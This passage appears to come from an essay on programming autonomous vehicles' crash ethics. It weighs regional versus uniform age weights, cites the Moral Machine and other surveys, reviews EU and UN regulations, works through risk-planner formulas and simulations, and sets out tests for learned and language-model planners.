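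The method's defenders can reply that its content comes from whatever a particular society shares. Brändle and Schmidt require Rawls's best-known thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, only if citizens already accept it. If people in Japan share a commitment to special respect for the old, that commitment belongs among their starting points. Japan and Brazil are also liberal democracies, so "liberal" does not mean "Western". The rival methods rest on assumptions too, since weighting views by population presupposes that people count equally.

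These replies answer the charge that the method is Western better than the charge that it is liberal. The method rests on the moral claim that people who must live with a risk are owed reasons they could accept. That seems a fair demand for a pedestrian to make in any country, but it is not neutral. Brändle and Schmidt also concede that the public form of the method needs free discussion, which illiberal governments restrict. A manufacturer selling cars under such a government can't claim public justification just because a survey found no objections.

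Yaacov's threshold is more vulnerable to the objection. His system would learn its universal limits from philosophical writing on ethics, and religious and cultural traditions would shape only the local settings within those limits. If most of that writing is Western, Western philosophers would set the limits for every other tradition. A designer could add other sources to the training material, such as the Islamic ethical perspective on crash algorithms that Ezieddin Elmahjub and Junaid Qadir published in 2023.

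An overlapping consensus is reached within one society, so a Brazilian visiting Germany bears risk under a rule that nobody has justified to her.

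## One rule everywhere or different settings by region

The visitor's problem depends on how widely a rule should apply, which the designer has to decide along with the rule's content. In the running example, the single compromise rule is M, the moderate age weight. Under regional settings, cars would use N in the countries of the Eastern cluster, M in the Western and L in the Southern. Both plans assume that the law permits an age weight. The designer faces the same choice for other settings, such as the discount on risk to people who broke a traffic rule.

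### The case for regional settings

Self-government is the most principled reason to let the rule vary. The argument has three premises:

1. People who share a road system are entitled to decide together how to distribute its risks, as long as they respect everyone's rights.
2. The age factor distributes risk on a region's own roads.
3. People in different regions would choose different factors.
4. Therefore, each region may have its own factor.

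Countries already apply the first premise to speed limits and rights of way. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) defended it in comments on a proposed global regulation, writing that "state and local policy should continue to dictate what is safest" for a community. It also asked that automated vehicles obey local traffic laws wherever they drive.

But the premise applies only to groups that can make decisions together, and a moral cluster can't. The Southern cluster, for example, includes Brazil and France, which have no common legislature. Self-government therefore supports settings for countries, provinces or cities, and only once their institutions have chosen one. A manufacturer that takes a factor from a survey and installs it in a region's cars has made the choice for the residents. The third premise is also uncertain, because the Moral Machine couldn't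 show which factor anyone wants, and Krügel and Uhl found similar preferences about traffic risk across cultures.

The argument from acceptance is a more practical case for regional settings. Autonomous vehicles prevent crashes only where people buy and tolerate them, people will reject vehicles that follow a rule they find offensive, and regional settings would leave fewer people with such a rule. If all this is true, regional settings could save many lives. Suppose, for illustration, that the vehicles would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in some country, and an unpopular age factor delays them by six months. The delay would result in 500 deaths that the vehicles could have prevented, probably far more than the age factor itself could prevent or shift from one group to another.

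The premise that people would reject the vehicles over a difference of this kind is doubtful. In *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?*, Dizikes quotes Awad, who treats the effect of regional differences on adoption as an open question. The best-known evidence on buying intentions concerns cars that would sacrifice their own passengers, and people may care much less about how a car weighs the ages of two strangers.

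A third argument for regional settings is that road conditions differ, so the same number has different effects in different places, and designers should choose numbers for their effects. A car 1.9 metres wide that has to keep 1.5 metres from pedestrians on both sides needs a street 4.9 metres wide, so it can't pass through a 4-metre market lane. The clearance should clearly be smaller there, and the car slower. But one principle, such as a fixed limit on the risk to each pedestrian, could produce both clearances. The width of the lane doesn't change how much a child's risk should count. Every region also has both narrow lanes and wide roads, so the car should adjust to the street it is on, whichever country it is in.

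### The case for one rule

The argument from equal protection can also be set out in steps:

1. A manufacturer owes equal protection to people whom its vehicles endanger in the same way.
2. The side of a border on which people stand changes neither the danger nor their worth.
3. Therefore, the manufacturer should use the same factor on both sides.

People accept many differences that seem to conflict with the second premise. A pedestrian is safer in a town with a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour than in one with a limit of 50, but few would say that the faster town wrongs its residents. One could reply that a lower speed limit protects everyone on foot, while an age factor protects some pedestrians by exposing others to more risk. That is a serious objection to L, but it is an objection to weighing age at all, and it would still apply if every country installed L, which would fully satisfy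 the argument from equal protection. The argument seems to support a common limit on what any region may do better than it supports a common number.

Regional settings would also expose travellers to risks they had no say in. Visitors already have to follow local traffic law, but they can read a speed limit on a sign. An older man who walks across a border can't see that cars now give his risk less weight relative to a child's. Publishing the settings would help a little.

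The crossing itself is mostly an engineering problem. If the setting changed from N to L beside the parked van, the car could start towards path A and then turn towards path B. The designer can prevent this by delaying the change until the car has stopped or nobody is near it. European law already has a similar rule for vehicles with both a manual and a fully automated mode, which may switch between the two only at a standstill.

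Using different factors can also add avoidable risk. In the earlier example of two streets in one city, factors of 1.6 and 1.0 left both the children and the older men with more total risk than necessary. The totals would be the same if the streets were in different countries. But different children and different men would then face the risks on each street, and the children on the first street would be worse off if the cars on the two streets swapped choices. The avoidable risk is therefore a good reason to use the same factor throughout one road system, but a weaker reason to use it across two.

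Regional settings would also make testing more expensive. Three age factors and three discounts for breaking traffic rules make nine combinations, so a manufacturer with 10,000 test scenarios would have up to 90,000 runs to check (again illustrative). The actual increase would be smaller, because many scenarios contain neither a child nor an older person. Manufacturers also have to test for local differences whatever they decide about age. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* summarises a Chinese proposal for checking whether a vehicle follows the traffic rules of the country it drives in, using 12 core driving tasks and 398 criteria. Still, AAMVA expects a common regulation to significantly reduce redundant testing and certification.

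A less obvious drawback of regional settings is slower learning. Situations where the age factor changes the vehicle's path are rare, and a fleet divided equally among three settings would need about three times as long to gather the same experience with each as it would with a single setting.

### What the weights mean at a border

Suppose that 40 percent of the manufacturer's vehicles operate in the Eastern region, 35 percent in the Western and 25 percent in the Southern. These shares match the weights the designer gave to the three moral views, but the result still depends on what those weights represent.

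If they are credences about what is right, they are the same on every road. A designer with a credence of 0.40 in the Eastern view has that credence in Osaka and in São Paulo, because the flight gave her no new argument. By her own estimate, N scores 5.40 in both cities, M scores 7.40 and L scores 4.25. The average for regional settings is then:

0.40 × 5.40 + 0.35 × 7.40 + 0.25 × 4.25 ≈ 5.81

M everywhere scores 7.40, so she should install it in every country unless local facts differ. Most such facts, such as traffic speed, affect the planner's risk estimates but not the age factor. A few might change the scores. If children in one country travelled mainly by school bus while older people had to walk along the main road, a large age weight would put extra risk on people who couldn't avoid the traffic. L might then deserve a lower score there on all three views.

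The result reverses if the weights are shares of influence and each region may decide for its own roads. Every region then gets its favourite setting, which scores 10. Under M, the Western region also scores 10, but the Eastern and Southern regions score only 6, and the average is 7.40. Regional settings score 10 partly because the designer gave every view's favourite 10 points, so the more meaningful result is that the Eastern and Southern regions each lose 4 points under M.

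### Disagreement within a region

That loss assumes that everyone in a region holds the same view. Let p be the share of people in the Eastern region who hold the Eastern view, and suppose that the others are split evenly between the Western and Southern views. The average scores there are:

- N: 10p + 4 × (1 − p)/2 + 0 × (1 − p)/2 = 2 + 8p
- M: 6p + 10 × (1 − p)/2 + 6 × (1 − p)/2 = 8 − 2p

N beats M only if p is above 0.60. In the Southern region, if a share q holds the Southern view, L averages 2.5 + 7.5q and M averages 8 − 2q, so L beats M only if q is above about 0.58. In the Western region, M wins whatever the share.

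N or L needs more than a bare majority to beat M because M is a tolerable second choice for the people who favour N or L, while N and L are poor choices for most of those who disagree. Assuming that the dissenters split evenly between the other two views makes little difference. N is 4 points better than M on the Eastern view and 6 points worse on both of the others, so its threshold is 60 percent however the dissenters split. The threshold for L varies between 56 and 60 percent, depending on the split.

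Disagreement within regions also reduces the benefit of regional settings in cases where they score higher. If 70 percent of the people in each region hold the region's view, regional settings average 8.06 and using M everywhere averages 7.37, so the advantage falls from 2.6 points to about 0.7.

It isn't clear that real countries reach these thresholds. Awad and colleagues judged the individual variation they observed to be theoretically important but "not essential information for policymakers". That conclusion covers only differences between the averages of demographic groups. People of the same sex, age, income and religion can still disagree about the child at the kerb, and a designer would need to know how many do.

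A crude calculation suggests that a regional setting could at best tie with M. Assume that every respondent either always spares the younger group or ignores age and spares each group half the time. A country's AMCE for age then equals the share of people who always spare the young. The AMCEs range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so at the lower end 60 percent of people would ignore age. If all of them hold the Eastern view, N and M tie. At the upper end, 60 percent would always favour the young. Even if all of them want the large weight, and everyone else holds the Eastern view, L only ties with M. No country between these extremes would do better with a regional setting than with M.

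The exact ties are a coincidence of the illustrative scores, and other mixtures of people could produce the same AMCEs. Still, a manufacturer has no good reason to assume from the survey that 60 percent of a region's residents share the view named after that region.

American data suggest that the labels could even mislead. In Bigman and Gray's reworded study, 61.1 percent of American participants chose equal treatment when given that option. If all of them held the view labelled Eastern, N would narrowly beat M in the United States, although the regional plan would install M there.

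### Letting each passenger choose

If disagreement within regions is a problem, the answer might be to let each car have its own setting. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control that lets passengers set how much the car values its occupants' lives compared with other people's. The settings range from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The knob would shift the choice from the manufacturer to the user, and perhaps some of the legal responsibility too. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ask whether a buyer who knowingly chose one version of an algorithm would be to blame for the harm it did.

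On the narrow street, Contissa and colleagues' knob would have no effect, because the passenger is safe on both paths. A second knob for age would let the passenger decide how much an old man's risk counts compared with a child's, though neither pedestrian has given her that authority. Individual settings therefore can't be justified by the argument from self-government, which holds that the people who share the risk should decide.

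When passengers have a stake in the outcome, many would set the knob to favour themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of US residents in 2015. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey it averaged only 23 percent when the sacrifice would save just one.

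The third survey asked participants to imagine riding with another person, in some cases a family member. Most still rated the sacrifice as moral, but the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, participants distributed 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy.

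Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person is tempted to benefit from other people's restraint without showing restraint themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a self-protective setting removes 1 unit of risk from a car's occupant and adds 3 units to people outside it. Each occupant is 1 unit safer with that setting, whatever everyone else chooses. But if everyone chooses it and the added risk spreads evenly, each person avoids 1 unit of risk and takes on 3.

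Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) use this structure in *Autonomous Cars* to argue for a mandatory ethics setting, the same in every car, that minimises overall harm. People who would choose the self-protective setting if allowed could still have good reason to want a law that bans it for everyone.

Survey participants didn't want such a law. Their average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of a 0-to-100 scale in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a mandatory setting could delay adoption of the vehicles so long that the delay would cause more deaths than the setting prevented.

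They also caution that these answers date from the beginning of a public debate and may change. All the participants lived in the United States, so the surveys can't show whether the dilemma is equally strong in other clusters. What people say they would buy is also weak evidence of what they will buy, and robotaxi passengers buy rides rather than cars. The gap between 59 and 21 might be much smaller for someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi home in the rain.

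Himmelreich would let passengers choose a driving style, a position he also defends in *No wheel but a dial* (2022). This choice is easier to justify than the ethical knob, as long as a regulator limits the risk to others. A regulator could set similar limits for regional settings.

### A common floor with regional variation

A hybrid guarantees the same minimum rights in every region and lets each region choose its own settings within those limits. In the running example, the shared minimum might cap the age factor at 1.2. The Eastern region would still choose N, while the Western and Southern regions would both have M.

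| Plan | Regions may decide, residents agree | Regions may decide, 70% agree | One answer is right everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| M everywhere | 7.40 | 7.37 | 7.40 |
| N or M by region | 9.00 | 7.77 | 6.60 |
| N, M or L by region | 10.00 | 8.06 | 5.81 |

The hybrid comes second in each column, so it mainly suits a designer who doesn't know which column applies. Suppose residents agree, and her credence that regions may decide for themselves is 0.40. Weighting the first and last columns by that credence gives averages of 7.40 for M everywhere, 7.56 for the hybrid and 7.49 for full regional settings. The hybrid has the highest average for any credence between one third and about 0.44. If only 70 percent of residents agree, the hybrid scores higher than M only when her credence is above two thirds.

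These averages score satisfying a region's residents and finding the right answer on one scale, as if the two were comparable, so the exact thresholds are not very reliable. The general finding that disagreement within regions strengthens the case for one rule is more reliable.

European law is already structured as a hybrid. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it forbids the driving system from weighting people by personal characteristics when every option endangers human life. It also forbids the system from prioritizing the lives of occupants over those of people outside the vehicle, which rules out the egoistic half of the ethical knob.

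Above this floor, the vehicle must follow the traffic rules of the country where it operates, and member states can still regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate. The floor gives France and Germany the same ban on age weights in unavoidable crashes, although the survey places them in different clusters. A French region could not adopt L for such crashes, no matter how large a majority wanted it.

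The main difficulty with any hybrid is who sets the floor. People who favour N or M see a cap of 1.2 as a neutral limit, while people who favour L see it as a defeat. If regulators lowered the cap to 1, the hybrid would become a single rule for age. The floor therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on its popularity, such as an appeal to rights. Regional choice is easier to defend for settings that nobody could reasonably call discriminatory, such as when a car uses its horn or how long it waits for a gap at a junction.

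### What the UN rules leave to countries

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. One purpose is to prevent fragmented national approaches, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The common part is mainly about showing that a system is safe. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal overview written before the vote, manufacturers have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this in a safety case, a set of claims backed by arguments and evidence, which an authority or assessor reviews. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained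 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Inside Global Tech's outline mentions a duty to avoid collisions and comply with traffic laws, but no weights for dividing risk among people. The comparison with a human driver may also allow for local standards, since careful drivers in Jakarta and Oslo will handle a crowded junction differently. Officials have been drafting a guidance document to harmonise how manufacturers and authorities apply the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives September 2026 as the date for submitting a refined version.

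The rules bind countries to different degrees, depending on which of two treaties they have joined. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted on identical requirements under both. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, participating countries accept vehicles approved in any one of them without further controls. More than half of the parties voted, and the vote was unanimous.

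The regulation under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in early October 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 parties six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027. A party can accept the regulation but declare that it will not start applying it on that date.

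The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which provides no mutual recognition. The agreement's regulations are templates that each country must turn into domestic law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, explains that each party is expected to start incorporating "parts or all" of the text. A party that cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's mandatory national standards will go beyond the common text, with more detailed technical requirements and stronger requirements for training and informing users.

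Moral questions can enter even a technical text. At a meeting in May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to the session report, the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, and some experts questioned whether cars should have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a meeting in July. Although the clusters differ in how strongly they favour humans over pets, the experts discussed a single common definition and did not suggest regional versions.

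Companies that want to operate in several regions will soon face these differences. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private robotaxi fleets in the United States and China more than doubled in 2025, to a combined 8,000 vehicles. The agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. The two countries belong to different moral clusters, and neither takes part in mutual recognition. An operator that ran the same software in both would have to satisfy two national authorities, even if it never adjusted an age factor.

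The regional adaptations that regulators discuss mostly concern traffic law. AAMVA wants manufacturers to document how their systems handle differences between jurisdictions and to update the software when local rules change. It also proposes a way for local authorities to tell operators about school zones, construction sites and temporary restrictions. A city could use the same channel to lower the speed of every automated car near a school. That would protect the children there without anyone having to weigh their risk against an older man's.

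## Building the rule into a vehicle and testing it

Driving slowly near schools makes conflicts between road users rarer, but the vehicle still needs a rule for the remaining ones. Most of what designers know about the rules people want comes from crash dilemmas, and critics doubt that these dilemmas can guide the design of a real vehicle.

### Do crash dilemmas help designers?

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, thinks trolley cases mislead because the person at the switch makes only one decision and knows what will happen, while a vehicle makes a long sequence of decisions without knowing exactly where everyone is or what they will do next. She expects most vehicles to use a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the software gives each possible state of the road a probability and updates it as sensor readings arrive.

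A system that learns from rewards also can't discover the right answer to a dilemma by itself. Roff points out that engineers would have to train it on similar cases hundreds or thousands of times, after specifying which outcome counts as right. Philosophers don't agree on that. She would rather engineers examined what their rewards include and how the vehicles will change cities, such as whether automated deliveries will reach poor neighbourhoods without a grocery shop.

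*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the use of simplified dilemmas. The ideal gas law describes real gases well even though it falsely assumes that particles have no size, and a simplified crash can likewise isolate what matters morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and a car could save the crowd only by accelerating into him. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake instead, which suggests that it also matters whether a vehicle kills people or allows them to die.

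He uses the standard formula for decisions under risk to show where this lesson belongs:

expected utility of an action = sum over possible situations of (credence in the situation × utility of the outcome)

Dilemmas help to set the utilities, while the credences about the road come from sensors and predictions. The vehicle needs utilities even if nothing it detects or predicts is ever certain.

Keeling and Roff disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Keeling concedes that nobody should feed dilemmas into a crash algorithm, because a vehicle rarely knows the outcomes and its software may contain no explicit rules. Roff wants engineers to be open about the values in their reward functions, which serve much the same purpose as Keeling's utilities. They still disagree about whether dilemmas help anyone to choose those values. Dilemmas, including those in the Moral Machine, can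 help to show that a feature matters, but not how much it matters.

### From a moral rule to a distribution of risk

On a real road, a moral rule usually moves risk from one person to another. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, give the example of a car driving between a cyclist and a truck. If it moves towards the truck, it endangers the cyclist less and its own passengers more. They cite a 2014 Google patent describing how a vehicle could position itself in its lane to minimise its own exposure to risk.

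In its simplest form, the calculation is:

weighted risk of a path = sum over road users of (weight × probability of collision × harm)

The settings N, M and L differ only in the weight they give a child. The probability depends mainly on predicting where people will go. To estimate harm, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner first calculates how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed:

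speed change of A = mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B) × relative speed

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. A second formula converts this change into harm between 0 and 1:

harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1 × speed change − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records and have separate values for people inside and outside a vehicle. The term c_area depends on where the impact occurs. The result approximates the probability of at least a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

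The vehicle's decisions may still depend partly on age, even though the formula leaves it out. A 25-kilogram child's speed would change by 9.8 metres per second in the same collision, so a planner that estimated each pedestrian's mass would treat the collision as slightly worse for the child than for the adult. The American constants may also be wrong for other countries' vehicles and roads. Correcting them would be a regional adjustment based on facts and would not require cultural weights.

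### Ethical valence theory

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a method that vehicles would use only when they can't avoid a dilemma. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the likely injury. Everyone also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person. Two formulas measure the claims:

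harm = vulnerability × change in velocity

expected harm of an action = sum over possible results of (probability of the result × harm)

Vulnerability is 1 / (1 − probability of serious injury), so it rises with the severity of the impact. The example ranking, based on studies of Western preferences, puts child pedestrians first, then older pedestrians, child passengers, older passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers.

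A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless its passengers would face a severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless someone with a higher valence would face a severe risk. A risk is severe if the change in velocity exceeds a threshold, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian.

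Evans and colleagues simulate a car that can hit an oncoming vehicle, a child on foot or a wall.

| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At 54 km/h, every option exceeds the threshold for a severe risk, so the altruistic car minimises its own passengers' expected harm and aims at the child. Aiming at her carries an 80 percent chance of hitting her, which harms nobody inside, and a 10 percent chance each of hitting the oncoming vehicle (harm 8.77) or the wall (15.80). The passengers' expected harm is 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46, compared with 7.02 for aiming at the vehicle and 12.64 for aiming at the wall. A buyer who chose "altruism" might be horrified by this result, which depends as much on the threshold as on the profile.

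The method is also less suited to regional settings than it seems. Evans and colleagues suggest that valences could follow local surveys. But valences are ranks, and survey respondents in all three clusters favour the young, so every region could end up with the same order. The ranking would omit how strongly each cluster favours the young, which is most of the difference between the clusters on age. Like a rulebook that ranked children first, the altruistic profile would protect the child on the narrow street however great the risk to the man, so no valence table can express the difference between M and L.

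Evans and colleagues acknowledge that rules like Germany's could limit valences to types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians. They assume in their simulation that the car has perfect information about everyone's position.

### A planner that combines several principles

The 2021 framework combines three principles because each gives absurd results by itself. If the planner only equalised risk, it would choose two certain deaths over a 1 percent chance of a trivial injury to one of the two people. If it only minimised the worst possible harm, it would choose certain, almost fatal injuries (harm 0.99) to everyone in a crowd over a 1 percent chance of killing one person. If it only minimised total risk, it could place nearly all of the risk on one person.

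The later planner, published in a journal in 2023, adds responsibility. For n road users with risks R1 to Rn, it calculates:

- average risk: J_B = (R1 + … + Rn) / n
- inequality: J_E = sum of the differences between all pairs of risks / number of pairs
- worst harm: J_M = (largest possible harm)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- responsibility: J_R = r1 × R1 + … + rn × Rn, where each r is at least 0 and below 1

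risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

A person's r is higher if they broke a traffic rule, if they had more room to avoid the collision, or if they brought a heavy vehicle onto the road. (The printed formula has J_B in the last term, but the explanation makes clear that it should be J_R.)

These formulas need one correction before a designer uses them. The formula for J_B divides by the number of road users, n, but the formula for J_R does not. With five road users, a person with an r of 0.5 therefore adds (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.3 times their risk to the sum of the two terms. Based on these terms alone, the car would gain by endangering that person more, which Geisslinger and colleagues meant to rule out. Dividing J_R by n as well solves the problem.

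Equal weights are a moral choice too. The 2021 paper considers a car that must either kill one person or injure five others, each with a harm of 0.2. Total harm is 1 either way, but the inequality and worst-harm terms are both lower if the car injures the five. If each of the five suffered a harm of 0.3, injuring them would cause 50 percent more total harm than killing the one. With the three principles weighted equally, the car would still steer towards the five, because that option has the lower combined score, 3.3 compared with 7.

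### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that counted only the vehicle's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner imposed much less risk on others than the selfish one, especially on pedestrians and cyclists. The vehicle's own risk was similar with both.

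The simulated accidents provide weaker support. The ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to other road users, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The researchers also left responsibility out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the vehicle. TUM (2023), where the planner was developed, announced that its research vehicle EDGAR would test the software on the street.

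Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates risk only from the vehicle's own perspective. A driver with the automated car in their blind spot can't anticipate its movements, even if the car can see the driver perfectly. The objection seems fair about perception but is less convincing about harm, since the planner's formula already gives the lighter party the larger change in speed.

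Their own planner can minimise the vehicle's risk, the other road users' risk, or the average of the two. In 683 scenarios, minimising the average reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent compared with minimising only the vehicle's risk, and raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. Minimising only the other road users' risk led to the highest total risk, because the vehicle took on so much itself. Here too, the other vehicles didn't react, and the researchers set by hand how well other drivers could predict the car.

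Passengers may accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users. In a survey about a "continuous trolley problem", Krügel found participants willing to do so.

### The child and the older man again

Suppose that the narrow street is now more dangerous. Path A carries a 2.0 percent risk of killing the child, and path B a 2.5 percent risk of killing the older man (both figures are illustrative). The designer multiplies the child's risk by the age factor:

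- N: 2.0 × 1.0 = 2.0, less than 2.5, so the car takes path A
- M: 2.0 × 1.2 = 2.4, less than 2.5, so the car takes path A
- L: 2.0 × 1.6 = 3.2, more than 2.5, so the car takes path B

If the man's risk changes, so may the choice.

| Man's risk on path B | N | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | B | B | B |
| 2.2% | A | B | B |
| 2.5% | A | A | B |
| 3.5% | A | A | A |

N and L lead to different paths only when the man's risk is between 1 and 1.6 times the child's. Suppose his risk could be anywhere from a hundredth of hers to a hundred times hers, with every doubling equally likely. N and L would then differ in about 5 percent of such conflicts, and N and M in about 2 percent. Cultural weights change the path only when the risks are close, so better brakes or sensors will often do more for both people than changing the factor.

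Close risks are common, however, when a planner can choose among many neighbouring paths. Suppose the car passes between the child and the man, and the risk to either of them halves with every 20 centimetres of extra distance. Compared with N, M moves the car about 3 centimetres away from the child, and L about 7. L's shift lowers the child's risk by about a fifth and raises the man's by about a quarter. Nobody on the street would notice the shift, but it could affect every such encounter across a fleet.

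### Checks before release

The designer can now vary the inputs one at a time and see whether the result changes.

| What to vary | How a failure would appear |
|---|---|
| Credences | M loses to N once the Eastern view's credence passes 0.60, so near that value a small revision would change the whole fleet |
| Scales | The winner changes when one view's scores grow, although no view ranks the options differently |
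| Option list | Adding near-copies of one setting changes which setting wins |
| Perception | The car changes direction as its estimate of someone's age fluctuates |
| Risk estimates | An ordinary measurement error reverses the path |
| Records | Investigators can't tell whether age affected the path |

She should also change several inputs together, since testing them one at a time can miss a change in the winner. M still wins if she either raises the Eastern view's credence to 0.50 or multiplies that view's scores by 1.6, but if she does both, N wins by about 9.2 to 9.0.

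Perception errors affect the three settings differently. If the system assigns a probability q that the figure at the kerb is a child, and gives anyone else a weight of 1, the expected weight under L is 1 + 0.6q. The car takes path B only if 2.0 × (1 + 0.6q) exceeds 2.5, which means q must be above about 0.42. If successive camera frames give 0.45, 0.40 and 0.44, the car steers right, left and right again. Averaging over several frames would reduce this switching but slow the car's response. Under M, the expected weight never exceeds 1.2, so the car takes path A whatever q is, and N doesn't need an estimate of age.

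If the system doesn't detect the child at all, the planner assigns her no risk, so the age factor has no effect. A detector that missed children more often than adults would leave children less protected under every setting. The designer should measure detection errors separately for children and adults in each market before anyone debates whether the age factor should be 1.2 or 1.6.

Errors in the risk estimates can matter as much as the choice of setting. If each estimate may be wrong by 10 percent, the planner could put the risk at 2.2 percent for the child and 2.25 percent for the man. Under M, it would then compare 2.64 with 2.25 and take path B. A regulator who saw only the vehicle's movement might conclude that the manufacturer had installed L.

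Good records would prevent that mistake. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, explicit risk formulas let investigators examine the vehicle's calculations after an accident. The log should contain the risk on each path before weighting, the probability that each person was a child, the age weight in force and the software version. Investigators can then repeat the calculation with an age weight of 1 to see whether the weight changed the vehicle's path.

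### When the driving is learned

These checks work only if the software contains an age factor that someone can change. In end-to-end driving, a neural network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking. The network may contain no explicit list of risks and no number for age.

One way to train such a network is to have it imitate human drivers. Geisslinger and colleagues mention ChauffeurNet, an early system of this kind, and warn that networks can decide badly in situations their training data hardly covers. Conflicts between the safety of a child and that of an older man are rare, so a network might not learn how drivers usually resolve them, let alone how they should.

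With reinforcement learning, the designer writes a weight into the reward, but the trained network may not act on it. Roff describes researchers who let a small drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate. Nobody would let cars learn about pedestrians by crashing, so engineers would have to simulate the dangerous cases. If only one training run in a million contained a child and an older man, raising the weight from 1.2 to 1.6 would hardly change the total reward, and the network might behave the same with either weight.

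The designer can still infer a factor from the car's behaviour. In a simulator, she starts with a much higher risk for the man than for the child and lowers the man's risk step by step. If the car switches from path A to path B when his risk falls below 1.3 times the child's, it behaves as if the factor were 1.3. She then repeats the test with the two people's positions swapped, at dusk, and with the two people in different clothing. If the inferred factor ranges from 0.8 to 1.5, the car has no single rule for a regulator to approve, even if the manufacturer's policy document states one.

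This kind of test also partly addresses Himmelreich's worry that ethicists write rules while engineers train networks. Keeling distinguishes a procedure for making decisions from an account of what makes them right. A network can therefore fail a test based on an age factor even if it never calculates one.

### When a language model plans the route past the child

A language model could plan by reading a description of the scene and naming a manoeuvre. Researchers can put Moral Machine dilemmas to such a model directly. Ng and Kasneci's audit and *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* both compare models' answers with the survey's results.

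Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that comparisons with the Moral Machine cover only half of moral competence, because they test only whether a model reproduces the distribution of judgments in a population. They don't test whether the model can identify the morally relevant features of a case and reach a judgment by a valid argument from moral principles. A model can do either without the other. For example, a model that spared the young in 75 percent of age dilemmas would match the worldwide average, but it might ignore a legal ban on giving weight to age. A model that correctly applied the dignity view would never distinguish by age, so it would match the survey badly.

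Even a perfect match would be a poor driving policy. A model could reproduce the 75 percent by choosing at random with those odds, but it would then act differently in identical situations.

The designer also can't find out how a model will drive by asking it about its values. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Nunes and colleagues in which models answered consistently within a questionnaire about abstract values and within a set of concrete cases, but the two sets of answers conflicted. A well-written explanation doesn't show why the model chose a path either. Kierans and colleagues say that short answers can score well on one benchmark of moral reasoning while revealing little of the reasoning.

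For a car sold in Germany, Japan and Brazil, a tester should describe the same scene on the same road in German, Japanese and Portuguese, and vary the wording within each language. If the Japanese description led to path A and the Portuguese one to path B, the car would have a regional setting that depended on the language of the prompt rather than on where the car was being driven. A Brazilian visitor who switched the car to Portuguese in Munich might change how it treated pedestrians there.

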